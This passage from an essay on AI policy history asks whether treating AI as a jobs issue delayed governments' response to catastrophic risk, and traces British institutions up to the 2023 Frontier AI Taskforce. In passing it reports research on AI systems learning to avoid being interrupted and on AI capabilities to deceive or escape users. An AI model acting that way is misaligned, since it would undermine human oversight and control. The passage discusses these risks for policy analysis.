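*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018) gives the fullest account of how the capacity might carry over. Making policy on near-term AI can create "processes and competencies" that help with long-term AI. Legal scholars had already begun to learn some of the technical details, and regulators would need staff with AI backgrounds. Institutions and norms can also outlast the problems that prompted them, because what is now long-term AI may one day be near-term AI. Officials used to dealing with existing AI would then have to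 deal with dangerous AI.

Baum counts technological unemployment among the near-term issues, so in principle the argument covers jobs. But the legal scholarship Baum cites is about robotics, liability for autonomous vehicles and responsibility for autonomous weapons. A lawyer working out who is at fault when a driverless car crashes has to learn how the car makes decisions. Labour policy requires less knowledge of how AI works, except where a jobs office forecasts automation itself and so needs people who follow AI research.

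Others doubted that the two sets of concerns were separate. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a 2019 article, "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI", that splitting the debate into two camps was a mistake, according to a summary by Ó hÉigeartaigh's institution, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought the connections between the two perspectives deserved more attention.

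*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) distinguishes four things people may mean when they call an AI issue "long-term": that it involves very advanced AI, that its effects lie far in the future, that it is uncertain, or that it could be extreme. Work on jobs could have prepared officials for the second of these, since a twenty-year forecast of automation gives them practice in planning for distant effects. But such a forecast usually assumes AI not much more advanced than today's and harm well short of catastrophe, so it gives them little practice with the other features of loss of control.

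Stix and Maas proposed a way for the camps to cooperate despite their disagreement. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means that people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. The method suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. For example, a researcher who fears that criminals will exploit a new language model and one who fears the eventual open release of far more powerful systems can both support more caution about what AI researchers publish.

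Their other examples are military AI, disinformation, and protecting people from manipulation by whoever controls AI systems. None is a jobs policy, although Stix and Maas expect job automation to become more disruptive as AI improves. A plan covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) comes closer to an agreement that includes jobs. It calls for the United States and China to slow AI development in a way that each can verify, and presents the slowdown as a remedy for both loss of control and massive job loss. A trade union and an AI safety group could support it for different reasons.

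Stix and Maas also recognized that their proposal might produce agreement on only a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly. A government gains no staff or legal powers by adopting such a principle. They warned too that AI policy would become more rigid as particular framings of the problem took hold, which is close to the delay argument. By 2023 the cooperation they wanted had not gone far. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, found the AI ethics and regulatory communities still struggling "to think two thoughts at the same time".

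### Would an office built to promote AI restrain it?

The main objection to this argument is that the capacity may not transfer to work on catastrophic risk. Suppose an official works in an office meant to spread AI through the economy, and her minister reports each year how many firms have adopted it. If she proposes that a developer hold back a model for six months of testing, she is asking her office to miss its target. Her colleagues may use their knowledge of the industry to argue against her.

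Economic officials leaned towards promoting AI in 2016. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, whose staff analysed the effects of automation on jobs and wages. He said in a speech that July that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]", because productivity growth depended on faster innovation. The National Science and Technology Council told policymakers that where rules threatened to slow useful products, they should look for ways to cut costs and barriers without weakening safety or fair competition. A government that thinks of AI mainly as a source of productivity that displaces some workers will want more AI and better retraining.

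Even an office set up to track dangers may be unable to take on a new one. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away. Under that rule, officials in 2018 would have had to leave out loss of control over AI, no matter how competent they were.

The best reply to the objection is that an office can promote a technology and restrain it at the same time, as transport agencies have done. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted the American drone industry to grow, and in August 2016 it opened American airspace to small commercial drones. It also restricted them to daylight, to 400 feet and to the operator's line of sight, banned flights over people, and planned to relax the limits as evidence of safety came in. The agency that regulates cars also favored automated driving and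 had the power to recall unsafe vehicles. But these agencies had a legal duty to protect the public and the powers to carry it out. An AI office without them would have needed new legislation, and worry about jobs gave legislators no particular reason to pass it.

Staff can also leave an office's purpose behind when they move. An official from an adoption office knows which companies to call, how to get treasury funding, and how to draft a definition of AI that lawyers will accept. This knowledge is useful to a new safety body with a different mandate, but it doesn't include the skills that such a body exists to provide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists capacities that governments should build, including evaluating models before and after deployment and using satellite data to verify that others are keeping to an agreement.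 It also advises them to look for experts in adjacent fields, and former jobs officials would at best count as such experts.

The most defensible version of the enabling argument is therefore that jobs offices may have supplied people who could set up a safety body quickly. The specialists who tested the models came from elsewhere. This head start would have saved only months. Britain took just over six months in 2023 to go from funding its taskforce to opening its institute, and a government with nobody who knew AI policy might have needed a year.

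## The argument that the frame made little difference

The arguments for delay and for enabling both assume that governments before 2023 thought of AI mainly as a jobs issue, and that this greatly affected what they later did about catastrophic risk. But job loss may have taken up less of AI policy than the famous forecasts suggest, and the state of the technology may have determined when governments acted, regardless of what ministers had discussed earlier. Nobody seems to have combined these doubts into a single published argument, so this view is also a reconstruction, though some numbers support the first doubt.

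### How much of AI policy was about jobs

The most detailed count covers the United States. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed on AI.gov as key strategic documents on AI. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs, recording the problems, solutions and events they mentioned and which of three broad frames they used: innovation (AI as a source of productivity and growth), ethics (its social and moral effects) or geopolitics (rivalry between states). A frame counted as dominant in a document if it appeared more often than either of the others. Innovation was dominant in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4, and no frame was dominant in the other 7.

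Forty-nine of the documents identified workforce and education as a problem, compared with 54 for security and military matters and 41 for fairness and bias. But the agencies mostly wanted more skilled people. The problem they raised most often was the need to realise AI's benefits, and one of their four most common solutions was to train more workers in science, technology and AI. Calls to reform the social safety net or redistribute income through taxes were so rare that Schiff dropped them from the analysis. The White House's December 2016 report, with its proposals on unemployment insurance and wages, was therefore atypical of what federal agencies wrote about AI.

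They wrote even less about catastrophe. The press heavily covered Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's repeated warnings that AI might threaten humanity, but Schiff found such warnings "hardly present" in the documents. General AI came up as a problem fewer than 63 times, which is less than once per document and below Schiff's threshold for analysing it. Safety passed the threshold, but agencies rarely discussed it in terms of harm to people and often tied it to economic or strategic goals.

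The documents contain little alarm about either job loss or loss of control, which counts against the delay argument. If alarm about job loss had crowded out alarm about loss of control, the documents should contain plenty of alarm about job loss.

Schiff's figures could not have shown employment as the dominant frame, however much officials wrote about it, because it was not one of the three frames. Schiff also did all the coding alone, and there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. The documents come mostly from the executive branch, and members of Congress, who answer to voters worried about their jobs, may have talked about AI differently.

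*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the American press used several frames for AI, including jobs. It found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI in US news from 2012 to 2020. Language presenting AI as a race or rivalry appeared 1,702 times, and language about AI replacing human labour, such as "mass joblessness", appeared 688 times. As a share of AI coverage, the jobs frame peaked in 2015. "Existential risk" was one of many search terms for another frame, killer robots, which had only 480 uses altogether. More than 95 per cent of the articles used none of the study's frames, so editors could have run stories about loss of control without dropping the ones about jobs.

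Keyword searches like this miss a lot, including any article on retraining that doesn't use the listed phrases. The same data also contain some sign that politicians cared more about jobs than agencies did. In articles about AI replacing labour, journalists named Congress more often than any other US government body, and seven of the ten people they named most often were American political leaders.

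A defender of the delay argument would be partly right to reply that skills policy belongs to the employment frame too. If it does, 49 documents out of 63 is a very high proportion. But Schiff put two kinds of skills policy under one heading, so the count cannot separate them. An official who wants to retrain displaced accountants is treating AI's effects as a matter of skills, while one who wants more machine-learning engineers is worried about a shortage that holds AI back. The difference matters for catastrophic risk because a government that later needs people to test models can hire some of those engineers but has much less use for the accountants.

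Defenders of the delay argument could also make a broader claim, that officials didn't think about catastrophe because they saw AI in economic terms and focused on growth and adoption. Schiff's evidence fits this claim well. But the cause of the delay would then be enthusiasm for AI, and a government with no worries about jobs would probably have been even more enthusiastic.

Schiff suggests a further obstacle, unrelated to any of the frames. When broad commitments to ethics reached individual agencies, each agency interpreted them in terms of its usual work. The highway safety regulator was comfortable dealing with the safety and cybersecurity of self-driving cars but not with inequality across society. No agency's usual work covered loss of control of a general-purpose system, so that issue would probably have met the same difficulty even in a government that had not treated AI as a jobs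 issue.

### Other reasons for waiting

Even a government focused on jobs needed a reason to leave general AI alone, and in 2016 experts gave it one. The National Science and Technology Council accepted their view that general AI was decades away, and the covering letter to its report described human-level machine intelligence as very unlikely within 20 years. The council also had a historical reason for caution, because the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and they took 40 years. Obama talked a lot about jobs in *Wired*, but he relied on the same kind of expert advice.

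The same report contained a reason to trust such forecasts less. On an image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of about 5 per cent. The pace surprised AI experts. The Council warned readers not to extrapolate from success at one task to general intelligence. The warning was reasonable at the time, but it left officials with no rule for deciding when to change their minds, beyond a list of milestones that the Council wanted a subcommittee to watch.

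Expert opinion was less one-sided by 2019. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey from that year, which asked 98 AI researchers which social issues were relevant to AI research and development. Economic inequality was relevant according to 82 per cent, and a possible existential threat to humanity according to 42 per cent. The second group was a minority, and calling an issue relevant is only weak support for it. Still, an official who had seen the survey could hardly have dismissed the idea as a fringe belief. Expert scepticism therefore explains inaction in 2016 better than inaction in 2020.

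Krafft and colleagues feared the opposite mistake, that policymakers would neglect present harms in favour of future ones. In 40 policy documents, most definitions of AI compared it to human thought or behaviour, which suits hypothetical systems better than the licence-plate readers already in use. This evidence is about definitions rather than budgets or staff, so it does not show that officials worked on future AI. But it does show that in 2020 some informed critics worried that AI policy focused too much on the future.

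Governments also had very little to test. An institute opened in 2017 to study loss of control would have spent its first years on image classifiers and game-playing programs. But the lack of systems to test cannot have been a decisive obstacle, because governments acted in 2023 without truly dangerous ones. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) points out that interest surged before most of the seriously harmful capabilities existed, such as helping with large cyberattacks or deceiving and escaping human users. By 2023, though, a minister could use a chatbot for ten minutes and find those capabilities easier to imagine.

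Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, also gives a reason to think that much earlier policy might not have lasted. Rules aimed at future systems require paperwork and reporting at once, while their benefits arrive later and are hard to see, so they gather opponents before they have visibly helped anyone. A licensing law passed in 2018 would have had this problem severely. Leicht makes an exception for institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which built up expertise and met much less resistance when governments founded them. If that is right, the most important thing the employment frame could have delayed is a safety institute, and delaying a law would have mattered less than it seems.

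Even a receptive minister would have had few detailed proposals for governing advanced models to consider. In 2016 Bostrom and Soares mainly wanted research from the White House, and a British House of Commons committee asked for a standing commission on AI. Detailed proposals remained scarce for several years afterwards, partly because many of the people most worried about loss of control did not think policy would help. One member of the AI safety community recalled being generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, mainly because no policy seemed likely to help, and feeling uneasy about colleagues who sought positions of influence without knowing what they would do there. Another wrote that the pessimists had been far too gloomy about governance before ChatGPT and ought to learn more from the mistake.

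Slowing AI down was an especially neglected idea. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), written three weeks after ChatGPT's release, still had to argue that people who feared AI could cause a catastrophe should at least consider not building it. The culture of LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, may have contributed to this neglect. In a discussion there titled *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, one participant argued that the forum's norms favour saying what is true at any social cost, and so come close to forbidding politically effective speech. Slowing development "somehow" is too vague a proposal to draft into a bill, but according to a complaint quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, it is the only policy on which the people the complaint calls doomers mostly agree.

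These are the recollections and opinions of a few people, and Whittlestone and Clark, among others, were working on concrete proposals by 2021. The employment frame may also have contributed to the pessimism, since researchers would have had more reason to work out answers if officials had been asking about loss of control in 2018. However, the person who described those years blamed a shortage of good ideas rather than a lack of official interest. That counts against the delay argument, because officials could not have set proposals aside for the sake of jobs if they had none to consider.

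### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that the signatories included leading AI scientists and executives. Sunak's summit took place in November.

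The best evidence that these events determined the timing is that British, American and European officials all took up catastrophic risk in 2023, after a decade of working in different ways and under different laws. Events that affected all of them at once explain this better than the history of any one ministry.

The theoretical case for fearing loss of control had not changed nearly as much. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes one of the two most prominent arguments for existential risk from AI, and calls for an argument strong enough to match what it describes as an unprecedented level of international concern. Whether or not the criticism is right, governments did little during the years when philosophers were making versions of these arguments, then acted within months of a product launch.

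The effect of the two warnings of 2023 is harder to separate from that of ChatGPT. Hawking and Musk had also warned of catastrophe, but the federal documents that Schiff read contain hardly any sign of their warnings. By 2023, the people signing included the heads of the companies building the systems, and millions of people had used one of those systems. Nobody can say how the statement would have fared without ChatGPT, or how ChatGPT would have affected ministers if the scientists had kept quiet. But the open letter was a response to GPT-4, so it makes more sense to treat the letters and the products as parts of one shock.

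The press probably carried much of that shock to politicians. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate after ChatGPT, cites earlier research suggesting that national media are often the most important influence on the public agenda in countries such as Britain and Canada.

Official interest in AI was growing before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* found that mentions of AI in US legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports more than tripled from the Congress of 2017–2019 to that of 2019–2021. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*, China published rules on "deep synthesis", its term for a group of technologies that includes generative AI, on 25 November 2022. ChatGPT came out five days later. A government could therefore regulate AI without a shock like ChatGPT's release, although China's rules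 dealt with generated content and not with loss of control.

The shock also did not have the same effect everywhere. In African speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026, Iluobe and Selvan identify a group of governments they call "Development Champions", which present AI mainly as an engine of growth and pay limited attention to risk. Officials in those countries had heard of ChatGPT too. If the shock explains when governments acted, something else must explain which of them acted on catastrophic risk and what they did. The explanation might be that some had large AI companies nearby or money for a testing laboratory. It might also be the offices a government already had, in which case the employment frame could still have made a difference through them.

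### The policy window

Political scientists have a model for cases like this one, in which a long-ignored subject suddenly becomes policy. John Kingdon set it out in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that the model applies where people can reasonably think about the same problem in more than one way, and that it divides policymaking into three largely separate streams.

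In the problem stream, events and statistics persuade people that a condition needs action. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions and discard those that are technically unworkable or that clash with the values of the people who would have to approve them. The political stream consists of the public mood, interest-group pressure, and who is in power. When the three streams line up, a policy window opens, and what the model calls policy entrepreneurs try to attach their preferred solution to the current problem before the window closes.

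In 2018, loss of control met none of the three conditions. The experts said it was decades away, the solutions on offer were mostly research grants, and no voters were asking about it. ChatGPT and the warnings that followed changed the problem stream within about six months, and the political stream soon after. They could not do the same for the policy stream, because it takes longer to work out how to test a model or what a developer should have to report. The model therefore separates the question of when a government acts, which depends largely on a shock, from the question of what policies it has ready, which depends on earlier work. The argument about delay tends to treat these two questions as one.

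Earlier policy work can affect what a government does after a shock, even if it has no effect on when the chance to act comes. Suppose the same shock leads the cabinets of two neighbouring countries to agree in June 2023 to do something about advanced AI. Officials in the first country already have a costed plan for a testing laboratory, which opens before Christmas. Officials in the second have a plan for retraining grants, so they commission a review. It reports the following summer, after an election, to a minister whose priority is growth, and the country does not get a laboratory.

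Schiff found that many federal documents from 2016 to 2020 called for assessments of AI's risks and impacts, technical standards, and monitoring and reporting. These proposals responded to worries about unreliable, biased or untrustworthy systems. The 2023 executive order's requirements for developers look much more like them than like anything in a retraining programme. If earlier work supplied the solutions used in 2023, they came mostly from officials who had been thinking about how AI systems behave, and jobs policy contributed little.

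The measures adopted during the window also fit the model fairly well. Leicht counts the safety institutes as the main success. In Europe, safety advocates concentrated on getting rules for general-purpose AI into the AI Act, a bill already in progress. California's SB 1047, a new bill aimed largely at catastrophic harm, failed in 2024 after drawing organised opposition. By that December, Leicht thought the window had been too small for safety groups' ambitions.

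Companies can also use a policy window. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (2024) applies Kingdon's model to generative AI and treats ChatGPT's launch as further concentrating power in large technology firms, which are now key actors in policymaking. Those firms had the models, the specialists and their own ideas about regulation. A government with nothing prepared was likely to borrow from them.

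On timing, the model supports the view that the employment frame made little difference. ChatGPT's release, a shock from outside government, changed when policy was made, and it would have happened in November 2022 whatever labour ministries had been doing. Schiff, whose article the journal accepted eight days after the release, had suggested that a deep change in the American approach to innovation might need "an unprecedented crisis". ChatGPT had some of the effect of a crisis on ministers, though it was not one.

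The model leaves some room for the other two views on the quality of the response. The enabling argument still holds wherever a jobs office had prepared something that a safety body could use in 2023. So far, that seems to have been experienced administrators more than plans or legal powers. A version of the delay argument also holds if governments acted in the same year they would have anyway, but with less to offer because they had spent the previous years on retraining. If policy windows are short, that could do as much harm as starting late.

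People usually identify a policy window only after a policy has been adopted, so almost any history can be made to fit the model. The model is more useful for comparing governments that face the same shock with different offices already in place, because the shock is then roughly constant while the preparation varies.

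## Britain: from the 2016 inquiry to the AI Safety Institute

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Britain already had an Office for AI, an advisory AI Council and a national strategy that named artificial general intelligence as a risk. Its earlier AI offices therefore had as good a chance as any government's of helping it act on catastrophic risk. But ministers had set up these offices mainly to help the AI industry grow, and most of the specialists who began testing models for the government in 2023 came from outside government.

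### The Commons inquiry of 2016

British politicians paid little attention to AI in the early 2010s. When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, the government made no formal statement. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, DeepMind came up in Parliament only once that year, in a Lords debate on research spending.

The first serious parliamentary inquiry into AI grew out of "evidence checks", in which the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the government to set out the evidence behind a policy. According to the committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the government was unable to produce even a short statement of the evidence for its AI policy, so the committee decided to examine the subject itself. It started in March 2016 and reported on 12 October, the day *Wired* published its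 interview with Obama.

The committee asked for evidence on four subjects. The first was how AI would affect jobs and whether the government was preparing for the skills and training people would need. The others were economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. Anyone worried about catastrophic risk had to raise it under the last heading.

The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses. Its chapter on work cites an estimate by Frey and Osborne that 35 per cent of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years, and a Bank of England suggestion that the number of jobs at risk could reach 15 million. The accountancy firm Deloitte said that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable than jobs paying £100,000 or more. Witnesses disagreed about whether new jobs would replace the old ones, and the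 committee didn't take sides. It concluded that people would have to keep retraining, and that the government had failed to lead.

The committee had good grounds for that complaint. Ministers still hadn't published a digital strategy due in January 2016. In 2014 the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, an official body, had produced scenarios for a more automated labour market, but the committee found no sign that the government had engaged with them. In July 2016 ministers announced that they would close the commission. When the committee asked about AI's effects on the economy and employment, the government first replied with a list of only outside experts and institutions that were discussing the subject.

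The argument that concern about jobs crowded out catastrophic risk fits poorly with Britain in 2016. Members of Parliament were interested in AI's effect on jobs, but the government was neglecting both jobs and catastrophic risk. The committee quoted the head of Nesta, an innovation charity, on how Britain was governing AI: "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

Researchers who study human extinction took part in the inquiry. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two allied groups sent a joint submission, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Oxford institute gave evidence in person. The committee mostly quoted them on problems less dramatic than extinction. Cotton-Barratt said nobody really knew how DeepMind's Go program had outplayed the best human player, and supported a push for AI systems whose decisions people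 could examine. He also discussed the privacy of medical records. The Global Priorities Project, which the Oxford institute helped run, supplied one of the report's optimistic passages about automation, suggesting that "jobs we cannot yet imagine" might replace those that disappeared.

In their joint submission, the institutes mainly asked for a "Warnock-style" commission, a process that had already worked in Britain for another new and unsettling technology, IVF. The philosopher Mary Warnock had chaired an inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, and her report led to a permanent regulator for fertility treatment.

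The committee's own discussion of safety and control is brief and mainly about verification, which means checking that a system works as intended and doesn't behave in unwanted or unpredictable ways. Witnesses said the usual methods for checking software did not work on systems that keep learning after people start using them. The committee also cited two pieces of research from June 2016 that were directly relevant to loss of control. One was work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", which would let people repeatedly interrupt an AI system without it learning to avoid being interrupted. The other was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper the White House quoted that autumn.

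In its introduction, the committee quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. It also quoted a lecture at the Cambridge existential-risk centre in which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described what AI could do as "specialised tricks". The committee therefore knew about the problem of controlling advanced AI, but treated it as one engineering difficulty among several, alongside bias, privacy and liability for driverless cars.

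The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission's members would include philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers. They would set principles for AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". With that remit, the commission could have considered whether some systems were too dangerous to build.

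The government never set up the commission. UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the official list of the inquiry's publications, shows that the Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the idea on 21 October 2016 and that the committee published the government's reply to its report on 16 January 2017. The Royal Society and the British Academy were already running a rival review of how Britain should govern data and machine learning, and on the day the committee reported, the Royal Society (2016) said it hoped the government would use the results. The day after the government's reply appeared, the two professors leading that review said in a Royal Society (2017) statement that they welcomed a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation. That sounds like a promise to consult experts rather than to create an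 institution.

Matt Hancock, the minister responsible for digital policy, later gave a reason for keeping this kind of work out of the Turing Institute. He told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose *AI in the UK* inquiry reported in April 2018, that he wanted the institute to champion AI research, take industrial sponsorship and work directly for companies, so he didn't want it to do the thinking on ethics too.

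The delay argument needs a proposal that officials set aside before 2023, and the commission is the closest British case. But Hancock's reason was a conflict of interest, and nobody involved seems to have said that jobs mattered more. It is also uncertain how much the commission would have done about loss of control. With existential-risk researchers giving it evidence, it might have returned to the subject every year as models improved, but it might equally have spent its time on facial recognition and medical data, which were more pressing for most of the witnesses in 2016.

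### An office for growth

The government then commissioned a review of how Britain could build a bigger AI industry, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive. The review came out in October 2017 and the government's industrial strategy followed a month later, according to a minister in the House of Lords' November 2018 debate, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*. In April 2018 the government and the industry agreed an AI Sector Deal worth nearly £1 billion.

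This led to an Office for AI and an AI Council, which reflected the government's desire for the AI industry to succeed. The Office was a joint unit of the business and digital departments, responsible for AI policy across government. The Council, which started work in 2019, had members from companies, universities and the public sector, and met quarterly to advise the Office. Pesenti told the Lords committee that he wanted one or two large companies and some start-ups on the Council, and that it should report every year on Britain's progress against agreed measures.

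Ethics went to a separate body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Hancock compared it to the fertility regulator that grew out of Warnock's inquiry, though he said it would advise rather than regulate. The Centre was the closest thing to a successor for the commission proposed in 2016. Its planned work included an ethical framework, standards for using data, and data trusts, which are arrangements for organisations to share data safely. Hancock worried about giving it too much to do at the start.

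Another programme, the National Retraining Scheme, was responsible for helping people who might lose their jobs. The Lords committee thought the scheme was promising, but noted that ministers had not explicitly addressed the inequality that automation might cause, either in the industrial strategy or in their evidence to the committee. The Office for AI was interested in employment mainly because companies could not find enough people to build AI. Public money paid for 1,000 new doctoral places over five years and helped to fund up to 2,500 places on master's courses in AI and data science for graduates of other subjects.

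The Office and the Council were therefore meant to promote economic growth, and jobs policy was mostly limited to addressing a shortage of engineers. Schiff found a similar pattern in American federal documents of the same period. To fit the British facts, both the delay argument and the enabling argument have to be about treating AI as a source of economic growth rather than as a jobs issue.

The Lords committee was also worried about who was responsible for AI policy. One witness complained of "a proliferation of different bodies" even before the government announced the three new ones. The committee recommended that the Office for AI write a national policy framework and coordinate the other organisations, and that the government make clear which cabinet minister was responsible for it. By the end of the decade Britain had an office responsible for AI policy in general, but nobody had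 yet asked it to take responsibility for the risk of losing control of AI.

### The AGI passages of 2021

That changed, at least on paper, in September 2021, when the Office for AI published the UK government's *National AI Strategy*. The University of Birmingham traces the strategy to the Hall-Pesenti review, and most of it follows the review's approach. It aims for more AI discoveries made and sold in Britain, the greatest possible economic growth from AI, and the world's most trusted and "pro-innovation" system for governing it. On work, the strategy mostly describes a skills shortage. There were more than 110,000 AI and data science vacancies in 2020, and employers found 69 per cent of such posts hard to fill.

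The document also contains two passages about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the first, the government conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" and that AI researchers have been saying since the 1950s that great things are about 20 years away. But it said that worry about AI systems that don't share human aims is not confined to the fringes of the field. It would concentrate first on the effects of existing systems, while watching how the technology developed and taking the possibility of AGI seriously. In the later passage, the government said more directly that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with what people want.

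Three commitments followed. Within six months, the government would set up "horizon scanning", a routine search for future problems, to become more aware of AI safety. The Office for AI would coordinate a government-wide assessment of long-term safety and risks, which would also cover how much technical expertise the government had and whether it needed research infrastructure. Over a year or more, officials would work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

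The strategy made the Office responsible for coordinating an assessment of long-term risk more than a year before ChatGPT was released. But that responsibility was limited to assessing and understanding the risk. The strategy did not require the Office to test any models, provided no budget for this work, and set no date for publishing the assessment. The two commitments on long-term and catastrophic risk come last in a list of ten actions on governing AI.

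It is unclear who added the AGI passages, because the strategy doesn't attribute them. The Office for AI published the document, and the AI Council helped to develop it. In February 2021, ministers had already referred to the Council's ideas in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But Hall, the Council's best-known member, is an unlikely source. When a peer asked her in 2023 about the chance that AI would kill everyone, she told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry that it would not happen in our lifetimes. She thought regulating facial recognition was more important than managing the risks of generative AI.

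People outside government had been pressing for something like this. Three months before the strategy, *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, set out how Britain should prepare for extreme risks. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, had advised the prime minister's office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. Angus Mercer had been a policy adviser in a cabinet minister's office. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a policy paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended making a particular person responsible for preparing for the risks of very advanced AI.

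The strategy's page on AGI links to a 2016 magazine article headed "Yes, we are worried about the existential risk of artificial intelligence", so whoever drafted the page knew where to find the researchers' side of the dispute. All this makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that existential-risk researchers influenced the text, either directly or through officials who had read their work.

Whoever wrote the passages, a growth office published them in a growth strategy, and two economic ministers signed the foreword. British officials in 2021 could therefore think about AI in economic terms and still take in a warning about control, contrary to the strong form of the delay argument. The passages are also some of the best evidence for the enabling argument. If Britain had not wanted an AI industry, there might have been no national AI strategy for people worried about AGI to put their warning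 in.

Later events support the other side of the argument. There is little public sign that the Office for AI's promise to take non-aligned AGI seriously had produced results by the end of 2022. The strategy had also promised a white paper on regulating AI in early 2022, but the Office did not publish it until March 2023, eighteen months after the promise on AGI. The white paper was the Office's main regulatory document, and it addressed a different set of problems. According to Lord Lipsey, the peer who asked Hall about human extinction, it told regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical or low ones. He thought it had avoided the question of what to do about an unlikely but enormous disaster.

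Assessing the government's expertise should have been simple, since almost no one in the responsible department turned out to have worked on frontier models. An assessment finished on time in early 2022 could have led ministers to start hiring a year before they did. Britain may have lost some time here, and the cause looks like the one the delay argument predicts, because an office staffed to promote an industry seems to have done little with its duty to study a technical danger. It is hard to say how much of this was the office's fault, because Britain had three prime ministers in 2022 and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November.

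### The taskforce of 2023

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Hall recalled that the original question was whether Britain should develop its own large language models. Within months the taskforce was working on safety. She called the change the "March pivot" because the white paper had come out at the same time as the open letter calling for a pause, just as ministers were starting to worry about existential threats.

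The change was complete by 7 September, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name in its first progress report and described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. An office several layers down in a department would have struggled to get the same attention from them.

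According to Hogarth, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the taskforce, employed about 1,500 civil servants when he arrived in June, and only one was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had put his PhD on hold to join the department in April, after the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, recruited him. Before he joined, the department responsible for AI policy apparently had nobody with that background.

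Eleven weeks later, the taskforce reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience, which it described as a roughly tenfold increase. Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the total at 150 years by 30 October, just before the Bletchley summit.

These figures add up the researchers' years of work on advanced AI, so they don't show how many people the taskforce had hired or how good its tests were. They also start from a single person with three years' experience, which makes fast proportional growth easy. An increase from three years to 50 is closer to seventeenfold than tenfold. The figures cover only one department, and the security services may have had specialists whom Hogarth's count left out. Muffy Calder, a Glasgow computer scientist with a role in national security, told the Lords committee that some organisations in that field had an approach to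 AI that was "quite advanced" and quite different from that of the rest of government.

Even so, a team that started with almost nothing was preparing to test frontier models within a few months. It had hired people whom Hogarth described as some of the hardest in the world to hire, which weakens one explanation for the shortage, that governments could not attract them. Recruiting them would have been harder in 2018, when far fewer people had worked on large models and a government job on AI safety would have seemed eccentric. But by 2021 a prime minister who wanted a small team of specialists could probably have had one.

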